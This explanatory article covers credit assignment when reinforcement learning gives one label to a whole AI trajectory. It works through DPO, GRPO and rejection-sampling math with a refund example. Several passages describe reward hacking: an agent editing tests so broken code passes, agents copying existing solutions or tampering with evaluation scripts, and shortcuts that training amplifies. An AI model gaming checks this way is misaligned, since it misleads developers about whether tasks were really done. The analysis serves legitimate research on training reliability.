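# When one label for a whole AI trajectory misleads training

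## How one label for a whole trajectory trains a model

Language models first learn by predicting text. To make a model good at a particular job, such as fixing software or answering customers, developers usually then train it further on its own attempts. The model tries a task, a person or a program judges the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the highly rated ones more probable. This is called reinforcement learning. It is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judgments are people's preferences between outputs, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program checks the final result. In both, an attempt commonly gets one judgment as a whole, even if the model took fifty separate actions.

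A *trajectory* is everything a model did on one task, from the prompt to the end, including its reasoning, calls to software tools and replies. A *step* is one unit of a trajectory, such as a line of reasoning, a tool call or a conversational turn. A *whole-trajectory label* is any single judgment of a complete trajectory, such as a score, a pass or fail, or a preference over another trajectory.

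An *outcome label* judges a whole trajectory only by its end result, such as the final answer or passing tests. A *holistic label* is one overall verdict on the trajectory from a rater or judge who could see the steps. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges, contains a typical prompt for producing a holistic label. Given this prompt, a language model reads an agent's whole trajectory, looks for errors and illogical steps, explains its reasoning, and then outputs a single TRUE or FALSE for whether the agent completed the instruction. A *step label* judges only one step.

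### A refund in six steps

Suppose a language model that can operate a shop's software handles a customer's refund request. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and the model must look up the delivery date before paying. This customer is eligible for a $40 refund. The model attempts the task four times. After each attempt, a program compares the shop's database with the correct end state (one refund of $40 on the right order) and returns pass or fail.

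| Step | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C | Attempt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the order | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. Read the refund policy | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 3. Check eligibility | looks up the date | assumes the order is recent | looks up the date | looks up the date |
| 4. Work out the amount | correct | correct | adds a fee by mistake | correct |
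| 5. Issue the refund | correct | correct | pays the wrong amount | pays twice |
| 6. Tell the customer | correct | correct | repeats the wrong amount | correct |
| Label | pass | pass | fail | fail |

Attempt B is a *flawed success* because it earned a good label despite containing a step that a careful reviewer would reject. It is also a *lucky path* because the unsound step happened to end in the right result. For a customer who had bought the item half a year earlier, the same six steps would have paid out money the shop did not owe. Not every flawed success is a lucky path. A coding agent that edits the tests until its broken program passes them also earns a good label, but its result is wrong.

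### From short clips to whole responses

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the best-known precursor to today's preference training, used labels for clips much shorter than a whole trajectory. To train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without a hand-written score, the researchers showed people two video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

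Earlier researchers had asked people for preferences over whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues asked about short clips instead, and gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, so they looked for the shortest clip that people could judge without puzzling over it. They then fitted a function to these judgments that scored each moment, and a clip's score was the sum of its moments' scores. The method therefore made at least some attempt to divide each judgment among the moments responsible for it.

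Later work on language models kept the comparison but no longer divided behaviour into moments. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes preference-based fine-tuning as a single-step decision problem in which the prompt is the only state and the complete response is the only action. This was a modest simplification for chat. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a typical response in early RLHF at about 500 tokens (words or fragments of words). Training now applies the same simplification to much longer stretches of behaviour.

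### Route one: a reward model fitted to preferences

The usual way to turn preferences into a training signal is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring strengths from pairwise contests. Chess ratings work on a similar principle. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it sets the probability that a person prefers the first at

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

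where $r$ is a score for the whole response. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

The score comes from a reward model, often a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs one number. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes the standard method. Developers fit the reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over many comparisons, where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between their scores into a probability. Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

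Suppose raters compare the refund attempts by looking only at the order record and the closing message, and they prefer B to C. Fitting the reward model to this preference raises B's score and lowers C's, but no term in the loss refers to step 3. The reward model reads the full text, so it could learn to value the eligibility check if enough comparisons depended on it. The pair that would teach this is A and B, but raters who look only at results have no basis for choosing between those two, so their choices are effectively random. Random choices fit best when the two scores are equal, so collecting more of them would not separate the scores.

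### Route two: direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the second stage of the recipe above. The model that best balances score against drift satisfies

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\beta$ is the weight of the drift penalty, and $Z$ depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, $Z$ cancels, and what is left is a loss on the language model itself:

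$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other one less likely. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get a larger weight. This weight multiplies the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens, so every token in a response gets the same weight. At the first update, when the model is still identical to its frozen copy, that weight is $+\beta/2$ for each token of the preferred response and $-\beta/2$ for each token of the other, in every pair.

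In the pair "B preferred to C", the two attempts share their first two steps, and if the wording is identical those terms cancel. They differ from step 3, where B assumes the date and C looks it up. Training on this pair therefore makes the assumption more likely and the lookup less likely, with the same weight it gives to the arithmetic slip that actually made C lose the comparison.

### Route three: GRPO

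Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, needs no pairs. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, each attempt gets a reward, and the algorithm computes an *advantage*, a measure of how much better the attempt did than the group's average. Training raises the probability of whatever has a positive advantage and lowers the probability of whatever has a negative one. For token $t$ of attempt $i$ the advantage is

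$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. There is a $t$ on the left of this equation and none on the right. Whatever the token was, it gets the attempt's value.

The rewards for the refund task are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the passing attempts get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the failing ones get (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

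| | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C | Attempt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each token of step 3 | +1 (check made) | +1 (check skipped) | −1 (check made) | −1 (check made) |
| Each token of the other five steps | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Training therefore reinforces the skipped check in B exactly as much as it reinforces the five good steps around it and the proper check in A. The proper checks in C and D get the same −1 as the mistakes that made those attempts fail.

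The rarer success is, the larger the push for a passing attempt. With pass-or-fail rewards, a case that *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) works through, the formula for a passing attempt reduces to $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, where $q$ is the fraction of the group that passed. If A had also failed, B would have been the only pass in four, and every token in it, including the assumption, would have received +1.73. A lone pass in a group of 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, gets about +7.9. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases. When nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow, so a single lucky path on a hard task can get a very large push. If all attempts pass or all fail, the rewards do not differ and the model learns nothing from the group.

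Training can change some tokens' probabilities more than others, even when their advantages are equal. If the model was already almost certain to produce a token, that token's probability can barely rise, so an unusual shortcut can gain more from the same +1 than the routine steps beside it. The original GRPO objective also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so if assuming takes fewer words than checking, each token of B counts for slightly more than each token of A.

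### Route four: fine-tuning on what passed

The simplest method is to discard the failed attempts and train the model to imitate the rest, which *DeepSeekMath* calls rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Every token in the kept attempts has a weight of 1.

For the refund task, that leaves A and B. The share that skip the check rises from one in four of the original attempts to one in two of the training examples. Dropping C and D removes their sound checks from the data along with the errors that came after them. *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO beat a version of this method that kept sampling from the updated model, and attributes the difference to GRPO's ability to penalise and grade responses. But the two methods also used different sources of reward, since the GRPO runs used a trained reward model and the fine-tuning runs used a rule that checked the answer.

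The same kind of label also has uses outside these four routes. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge tool-using agents, mentions choosing the best of several candidate trajectories when the agent is in use. This changes which attempt the user receives but doesn't change the model.

### How developers grade agents in 2026

Zhang writes that agent trajectories run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one setup for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang points out that GRPO gives a wrong tool call at turn 3 the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

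Laboratory reports show that using a single value per trajectory is nevertheless common. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training an open model with more than 10,000 environments in which a program can check the result of a software or terminal task. The developers sample several trajectories per task and use each one's reward minus the group's mean, applied only to tokens the model wrote. They exclude attempts that failed because the test environment crashed, since those failures don't reflect the model's performance. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes "outcome-based rewards at the trajectory level" for a vision-language model. For software tasks, the reward is based on test suites and regression checks, with an additional judge for the submitted patch. For tool-use tasks, it combines valid tool calls, consistent arguments, the final state of a database and a judge's view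 of whether that state meets the user's intent. The refund grader above is a simplified version of this.

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, applies one label to an even longer trajectory. When its agent runs out of room for text in the middle of a task, it writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that all the tokens in such a chain, including the summaries, receive the final reward. Training reinforces good summaries because the work that followed them succeeded. The main attraction of whole-trajectory labels is that nobody has to define what a good summary is.

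Cursor also dropped the division by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group is equally correct, only small differences in behaviour separate their rewards, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies those differences. Without the division, the refund advantages would be +0.5 and −0.5, still uniform within each attempt. Besides correctness, Cursor rewards coding style and communication, and penalises things like creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. It also penalises length, measured in tokens, tool calls and turns. When the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, the team added further rewards. All of these rewards and penalties still go into the reward for the trajectory.

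*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training agents at a smaller scale, on one or a few graphics processors. A grader can easily end up without information about how the agent reached its answer. In veRL, a widely used training library, the function that computes the reward often receives only the finished text and the correct answer, without a structured record of the tool calls. A developer who wants to know whether the agent searched before answering has to extract the calls from the text. Verma advises logging every trajectory in full, because a single number doesn't show how the agent earned it.

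### Two ways for the label to fail

The refund example contains two separate faults, and they call for different remedies.

One problem is *unlocated credit*. The label correctly marked C and D as failures but didn't show which step was to blame, so the sound eligibility checks in them took a share of the penalty. Over the four attempts, the check receives +1 once and −1 twice, while skipping it receives +1 once. This group alone would train the model to skip the check, but only because the sample is small. Wrong amounts and double payments are unrelated to the check in step 3, so over thousands of groups they will occur about as often in attempts that made the check as in attempts that skipped it. The pluses and minuses then settle towards the check's true effect on the label. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is called *credit assignment*. Here it relies on a large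 number of attempts, and how many extra attempts it needs depends on the statistics.

The other fault, *omitted matter*, affects the average that the pluses and minuses settle towards. If every customer in the training tasks is eligible, attempts pass equally often with and without the check, so the check's average credit is zero, and more attempts would only make that estimate more precise. A length penalty like Cursor's would make this worse by favoring attempts that skip the check, since they save a tool call.

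Different data can sometimes fix this, though more of the same kind cannot. If some tasks involve ineligible customers, the correct end state for those tasks is no refund, and attempts that skip the check begin to fail. The check then affects the label, and the only remaining problem is to work out which steps deserve credit. This works because skipping the check sometimes changes the final state of the database. If the agent had instead read another customer's private messages along the way, the final state would not show it, whichever customers the tasks included, and the grader would have to examine something else.

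Showing the judge the steps also doesn't guarantee that a step can change the verdict. Under the *AJ-Bench* prompt, the judge analyzes errors but bases its verdict on whether the agent completed the instruction. A judge could describe the missing eligibility check in its analysis of attempt B and still output TRUE, which would be correct under its instructions.

Averaging also works only if the model sometimes takes the step and sometimes doesn't, for reasons unconnected with anything hidden that also affects the result. Zhang constructs a case that violates this condition, in which an unrecorded fact decides which action the agent takes and every recorded attempt succeeds. The records then fit two opposite accounts equally well, one in which the action helps and one in which it hurts, and more records of the same kind can't show which is right. This mostly affects developers who train models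 on old logs, such as logs of human staff who could see a screen that wasn't recorded. Developers who can restart the task from the same point and try both actions don't have this problem.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, observes that software tests examine only the final state of the code, not how the agent arrived at it. The team reviewed one of its models' attempts at training tasks and found that 59.99% passed. In 4.32% of attempts, the agent searched for an existing copy of the solution, and those attempts passed 72.34% of the time. Attempts that tampered with the evaluation scripts passed only 41.47% of the time. The association between searching for a copy and passing is weak (a correlation of 0.054), and it may partly reflect which tasks have solutions available to find. Still, a behaviour that passes more often than average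 will tend to receive positive advantages, and collecting more attempts under the same tests would reinforce the copying more reliably.

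## Estimating the cost of not knowing which step mattered

Suppose now that the label accounts for everything that matters, so an attempt gets a good label only if it deserves one. The only remaining problem is that the label doesn't identify which steps mattered, so training needs more data. On a short task the difference may be too small to notice. On a long one it can range from a modest multiple of the attempts otherwise needed to more than anyone could run, depending on assumptions that a developer can partly check.

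### Why the other steps add noise

If a trajectory's score is the sum of contributions from its $H$ steps, and each contribution varies independently between attempts with variance $v$, then the score has variance $Hv$. A label for step 3 alone has variance $v$, because it leaves out the variation in the other steps. Averaging over $N$ attempts divides either variance by $N$, so measuring step 3 equally well from whole-trajectory scores takes $H$ times as many attempts.

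A pass-or-fail label is a little different because its variance can't exceed 1/4, however long the task is. As the task gets longer, the noise stays roughly fixed and the effect of each step shrinks. When a single pass or fail depends on fifty steps, a typical step changes the pass rate only slightly.

The training update has the same problem, because it multiplies a trajectory's advantage by a sum with one term per step. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), for long agent tasks, and *SocialRL* (2026), for multi-turn dialogue, both derive that the variance of such updates grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, provided the noise per step doesn't shrink toward zero. Using an order-of-magnitude argument of the same kind, rather than a measurement, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for a single action is about 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in single-turn reasoning.

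GRPO adds noise too. It compares every step with the same baseline, the group's average reward, which estimates the chance of success at the start of the task. By turn 30 an agent may already have broken something and have almost no chance of success, yet a sensible action at that point still gets the full penalty for failing. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a reason a shared baseline becomes less accurate over long tool-using tasks. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict success from the current state. Using that prediction as the baseline removes the mismatch but not the noise from later steps.

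Failed attempts can contain a lot of sound work. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first error in failed attempts at mathematics problems. More than 60% of the first errors came after the 50th step, so in most of these attempts a failing label penalised at least 50 steps in which Gemini had found no mistake.

### How many attempts one step needs

In the refund task, suppose that one customer in eleven is ineligible and that everything apart from the eligibility check goes right 55% of the time. Attempts that make the check pass 55% of the time. Attempts that skip it can pass only if the customer is eligible, so they pass 50% of the time.

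A standard formula gives the number of attempts needed to detect this difference at 5% significance (a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference) and 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing a difference that exists):

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.4975}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}560$$

That means about 1,560 attempts with the check and as many without, or 390 groups of eight. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number.

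| Pass rate without the step | Pass rate with it | Attempts of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 39,200 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 75% | 55 |

Most of these attempts are needed because the other steps can also fail. If those steps never failed, the two pass rates would be 100% and 91%, and the same formula would give about 80 attempts of each kind. A reviewer who knew the shop's rule could mark the missing check after reading one attempt.

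The calculation also assumes that half the attempts include the step. If only one in ten does, the total rises from about 3,100 to about 8,600. This matters for useful habits that the model has barely begun to show.

Training updates the model after every batch without running a significance test, and many of the wrong updates cancel out later. Each attempt also provides evidence about all its steps, so a 50-step task doesn't need 50 separate experiments. The figure of 1,560 is best read as the amount of averaging needed before a five-point effect stands out from luck. Until then, the model may drift towards or away from the check by chance.

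### When totals are nearly as informative as step labels

For years, theory suggested that not knowing which step mattered could make the amount of training data needed grow exponentially with the length of the task. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that this exponential growth doesn't occur under certain conditions.

Their setting is offline, meaning that one policy (a rule for choosing actions, such as a fixed version of a model) has produced all the data in advance. Each of $N$ trajectories has $H$ steps. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, which earns a true reward $r^*(s,a)$. The learner sees the states and actions but only the total reward $R$, which lies between 0 and 1. It also has a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and it picks the candidate whose step rewards best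 add up to the observed totals:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2$$

This is like working out grocery prices from receipts that list the items but show only the total. Enough different baskets determine the price of each item. But if customers always buy bread and butter together, only the price of the pair is certain, and predictions for someone who buys bread without butter could be badly wrong.

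The theorem limits that kind of error. For any new policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true average total and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average that the fitted rewards predict. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The important term is $C_{\text{sa}}$, the *state-action coverage* coefficient. It takes every combination of state and action, compares how often the new policy produces it with how often the old one did, and keeps the largest ratio. Earlier analyses mostly used *trajectory coverage*, the same ratio for complete trajectories.

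State-action coverage can be far smaller than trajectory coverage. Suppose a task consists of ten unrelated yes-or-no choices, the old policy flipped a coin for each, and the new one always chooses yes. Each yes is twice as common as before, so state-action coverage is 2. The sequence of ten yeses is 1,024 times as common, so trajectory coverage is 1,024. With 100 choices, trajectory coverage is about $10^{30}$.

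It is surprising that the smaller ratio is enough, because the fitted rewards could be too high at step 3 and too low at step 5 and still produce correct totals. The proof relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state depends on that state and not on how the agent reached it. So when many trajectories pass through the same state, each earlier half can be followed by any of the later halves. Errors in the later halves couldn't consistently cancel an error that varied across the earlier ones, so that error would show up in the totals. The totals therefore determine the partial sums at every state that the old policy visited often. The new policy can visit the remaining states only rarely, because $C_{\text{sa}}$ limits how much more common they can become.

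The guarantee applies to the value of policies, not to each step's reward. Moving some reward from one step to the next can leave every trajectory's total unchanged, so fitting to the totals can't detect the shift. But the shift doesn't change which policy is best. A developer can fit step rewards on half the data, use them to label the steps in the other half, and then run any offline algorithm that expects step rewards.

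### What the horizon factor means for data

An error proportional to $H^{3/2}/\sqrt{N}$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $N$ is the number of trajectories, stays constant if $N$ grows in proportion to $H^3$. Going from 10 steps to 100 therefore multiplies the number of trajectories in the bound by 1,000, if everything else stays the same.

This is an upper limit on what the method could need, not a prediction. The simple case of independent noise above gave a factor of 10 for the same change. Some growth would also occur with step labels, so the lack of them doesn't account for the full factor of 1,000. Jia and colleagues compared ARMOR, an offline algorithm designed for step rewards, with their own version for totals. On the same reward scale, the two bounds on data differed by a factor of $H^3$. They suspect that the difference comes from the part of their proof that moves from one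 policy's trajectories to another's, but leave the exact size of the difference open.

The result also holds for preferences between two trajectories, with the Bradley–Terry model replacing least squares. It applies both to training a separate reward model and to DPO. The bound keeps the factor $H^{3/2}$ and is also multiplied by $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of possible total rewards. The exponential part is about 7 when $V$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $V$ is 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better trajectory more than 99% of the time when the reward gap is 5, so it is hard to tell from their choices how large the gap is.

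### Step rewards that keep the best policy best

If developers can restart a task from any point, they can estimate step values directly by letting some policy $\mu$ finish the task many times from that point. Jia and colleagues also examined which of these estimates can safely serve as step rewards. One option is the Q-function, the average final result of taking a given action in a given state and then following $\mu$. Another is the advantage, which is the Q-function minus the average final result of following $\mu$ from that state.

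They proved that the advantage function of any policy $\mu$, even a bad one, can serve as the reward for each step. Along a trajectory, these advantages add up on average to the new policy's true value minus the value of $\mu$. Since the value of $\mu$ is constant, the ranking of policies doesn't change. Q-functions don't guarantee this, and they can fail even in a two-step example.

An agent chooses room B or room C and then one of two actions. The actions give rewards of 1 and 0 in room B, and 2/3 and 1/2 in room C. Under the policy $\mu$ used for the estimates, the agent goes to room B, and it would take the worse action in either room.

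| Plan | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room B, better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Room C, better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent trained on the Q-values goes to room C and loses a third of the available reward. Each step's Q-value includes the chance of later success, so adding them up counts the same success more than once. For algorithms that divide an outcome among steps, it is safer to reward each step for the change in the chance of success than for the chance itself.

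### Where the assumptions give way

The theorem requires a trajectory's total reward to equal the sum of its true step rewards. A refund's score isn't such a sum, because the refund passes only if the amount is right and the agent pays once, and a second mistake doesn't lower the score further. One can restore the sum by giving every step zero except the last, which gets 1 if the database is correct. But then the fitted rewards contain nothing about the eligibility check. An algorithm that plans backwards from the final state could still work out the check's value. GRPO doesn't plan this way, so the theorem describes the information in the data, not what a particular trainer extracts from it.

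The coverage requirement is often harder to meet. If no attempt in the data includes the check, the coverage coefficient is infinite for a policy that performs it, and the bound gives no guarantee. If one attempt in twenty includes the check, a policy that always performs it has a coefficient of about 20 or more, and the bound requires at least 20 times as much data as it would with perfect coverage.

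Jia and colleagues point out that the exponential saving disappears for language models when the state is defined, as it usually is, as all the text so far. The last state then contains the whole trajectory, so state-action coverage is essentially the same as trajectory coverage. The saving therefore applies best to tasks in which different attempts return to the same situation, such as the same database record or the same version of a program. Neural networks do generalise between similar texts, which these ratios don't account for, so real training needn't be as bad as the trajectory ratio suggests.

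### Results that find a gap

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied the online case, where the learner gathers data as it goes. If a single distribution of data would cover everything the candidate policies might do, learning from totals takes only about $H$ times as many attempts as learning from step rewards. This largely agrees with the offline result.

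They also constructed a family of two-step problems in which that agreement fails. The rewards depend on $d$ unknown numbers. With step rewards, the number of attempts a learner needs grows roughly as $d^2$, but with outcomes alone it grows exponentially in $d$. The problem is easy with step rewards because of their mathematical form, not because the data cover it well, and adding the rewards together destroys that form. Since two steps are enough to produce this gap, it can occur even in short trajectories.

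The same work identifies a risk in fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it. In the worst case, errors in the model keep the learner in a region where new attempts never correct those errors, however much data it collects. The offline theorem rules this out by assuming that the data already cover the relevant steps, and the online algorithm avoids it by fitting rewards and values together.

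When every step of a task must be right, the pass rate falls exponentially with the task's length. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a 10-step attempt passes 35% of the time and a 50-step attempt 0.5%. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simplified model that the signal-to-noise ratio follows the pass rate, so the batch needed for a useful update also grows exponentially with length. Step rewards reduce this to roughly linear growth. This doesn't contradict the offline theorem, because the theorem's coverage term includes the exponential growth. A perfect policy always reaches the last of 50 steps with no mistakes, while the current one does so in 0.5% of attempts, so the coverage coefficient is about 200.

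Motwani and colleagues found that easier tasks can substitute for step labels. They chained school mathematics problems so that each needed the previous answer, and rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model only for the final answer. The untrained model solved 3.57% of five-problem chains. Training only on chains of that length lowered this to 1.49%, while starting with single problems and gradually lengthening the chains raised it to 9.82%. After training on a random mixture of lengths, the model solved none, so the order mattered as well as including short chains.

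Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), compares learning from final answers with learning from step labels when the goal is to train a verifier rather than a policy. A verifier judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. According to Guo's theorem, learning from final answers takes about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as learning from step labels, where $n$ is the number of steps. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The theorem applies if different models can produce the same distribution of answers through different intermediate steps, and the gap disappears if they can't.

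Guo's proof doesn't fully establish the stated result. The two error bounds it combines differ only by logarithmic factors, so they don't by themselves give $n/\ln n$, and Guo only sketches the argument for the rest. The experiment is better evidence. On the MATH benchmark, with chains averaging 14.3 steps, learning from outcomes took 4.8 times as many examples. This gap is also compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues, which allows any gap that is polynomial in the number of steps.

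*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves that demonstrations can remove the dependence on length altogether when the learner sees complete correct chains and the underlying rule meets a condition on its complexity. But such a learner copies correct steps that a model in reinforcement learning would have to discover.

### Signs in a training run

The easiest sign to log is the share of groups in which all attempts pass or all fail, since GRPO learns nothing from them. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with pass-or-fail rewards, a group's update equals the standard deviation of its rewards times the difference between the average passing attempt and the average failing one. For a task with pass rate $p$ and groups of size $G$, that standard deviation is zero with probability

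$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With groups of eight, the probability is under 1% at a pass rate of 50%, and 66% at a pass rate of 5%.

Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculate that they make up 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of more than 215,000 problems. *EP-GRPO* (2026) logged a run on MATH with the same group size and found no variation in 59% of 16,882 updates. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late in training. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that up to 80% of prompts gave no gradient on tool-calling tasks.

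That share alone can mislead, because all-pass and all-fail groups call for different responses. An all-pass group mostly wastes computation. Liu and colleagues found that once every attempt at a prompt had succeeded, the prompt usually stayed solved in the next round, so they could skip it for a while. All-fail groups lack credit for partial progress. On a set of hard olympiad problems, Yang and colleagues found that more than 80% of groups had no success at the start of training, so any correct reasoning in those attempts received no credit.

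Larger groups help when success is rare but possible. At a pass rate of 5%, increasing the group size from 8 to 64 lowers the share of groups that give no gradient from 66% to about 4%. Bay and Yearick calculate that a task with this pass rate needs 69 attempts per group to get 95% of the update an unlimited group would give, while a task with a 50% pass rate needs 11.

Slow learning on long tasks is a less specific sign. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often each prompt contributed to an update with groups of eight attempts. Slow-learning prompts contributed an average of 2.14 times per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. But 22% of the slow-learning prompts contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt, so groups without a gradient can't fully explain the slow learning.

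A developer can test whether noisy credit is responsible by comparing short and long tasks that start with similar pass rates, so that groups without a gradient are about equally common in both. If performance on the long tasks still improves more slowly, the developer can then give them several times as many attempts per update. Faster improvement per update would suggest that noise was the cause. If the extra attempts make little difference, the cause is probably something that averaging can't fix, such as a skill the model never shows or a label that omits what matters.

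## Testing whether lucky or flawed paths will gain ground

The direction of training depends on how often each way of working succeeds. Calculating those success rates requires counting failed attempts too, so the number of flawed successes among the rewarded attempts is a poor guide to the danger they pose.

### Success rates set the direction

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved this for GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the attempts at a problem use sound reasoning, and these reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$. The other attempts reach it with probability $\beta$. The average reward is then

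$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

In a large group, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are close to $\mu$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. GRPO's formula then gives the average advantage of each kind of attempt:

$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{\beta - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

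If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the first is positive and the second negative, so sound reasoning gains probability on average and unsound reasoning loses it, even if sound reasoning was rare at first.

Suppose 20% of attempts are sound and succeed 90% of the time, while the other 80% are unsound and succeed 30% of the time. Then 18% of all attempts are sound and reach the right answer, and 24% are unsound and reach it, so about 57% of the rewarded attempts are unsound. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +1.18 and each wrong one −0.85. The average advantage of an unsound attempt is therefore 0.3 × 1.18 − 0.7 × 0.85, or about −0.24, while that of a sound attempt is +0.97.

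Fine-tuning on the attempts that passed moves the model in the same direction. Attempts with sound reasoning make up 43% of those a developer would keep, compared with 20% of the original attempts.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached the same condition by asking how many mistakes a grader can make before training goes backwards. In their model, types of attempt compete as in natural selection, and a type spreads if its average reward is above the population's. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a Python task with artificial grading errors. When good programs passed more often than bad ones, accuracy rose and the errors mainly slowed learning. When bad programs passed more often, accuracy fell.

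### A shortcut among the unsound attempts

The theorem compares sound attempts with all unsound ones combined, and the unsound ones can differ greatly. Suppose a model uses a sound method in 20% of attempts, with 60% success, and a shortcut in 10%, with 95% success. In the remaining 70% it guesses, with 20% success. The shortcut and the guesses together succeed 29% of the time, so the theorem's condition holds and the sound method should gain ground.

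At first, the shortcut gains ground. Its average advantage under GRPO is +1.24, compared with +0.51 for the sound method and −0.32 for guessing. Later changes are easier to follow with a simpler training method, fine-tuning on the attempts that passed. If the model imitates those attempts perfectly, each round multiplies a method's share of attempts by its success rate divided by the average success rate.

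| Rounds of training | Sound method | Shortcut | Guessing | Overall pass rate | Pass rate of all unsound attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 36% | 29% |
| 1 | 34% | 27% | 39% | 54% | 50% |
| 2 | 38% | 47% | 15% | 71% | 77% |
| 3 | 32% | 64% | 4% | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% | under 1% | 89% | 95% |
| 10 | 2% | 98% | under 1% | 94% | 95% |

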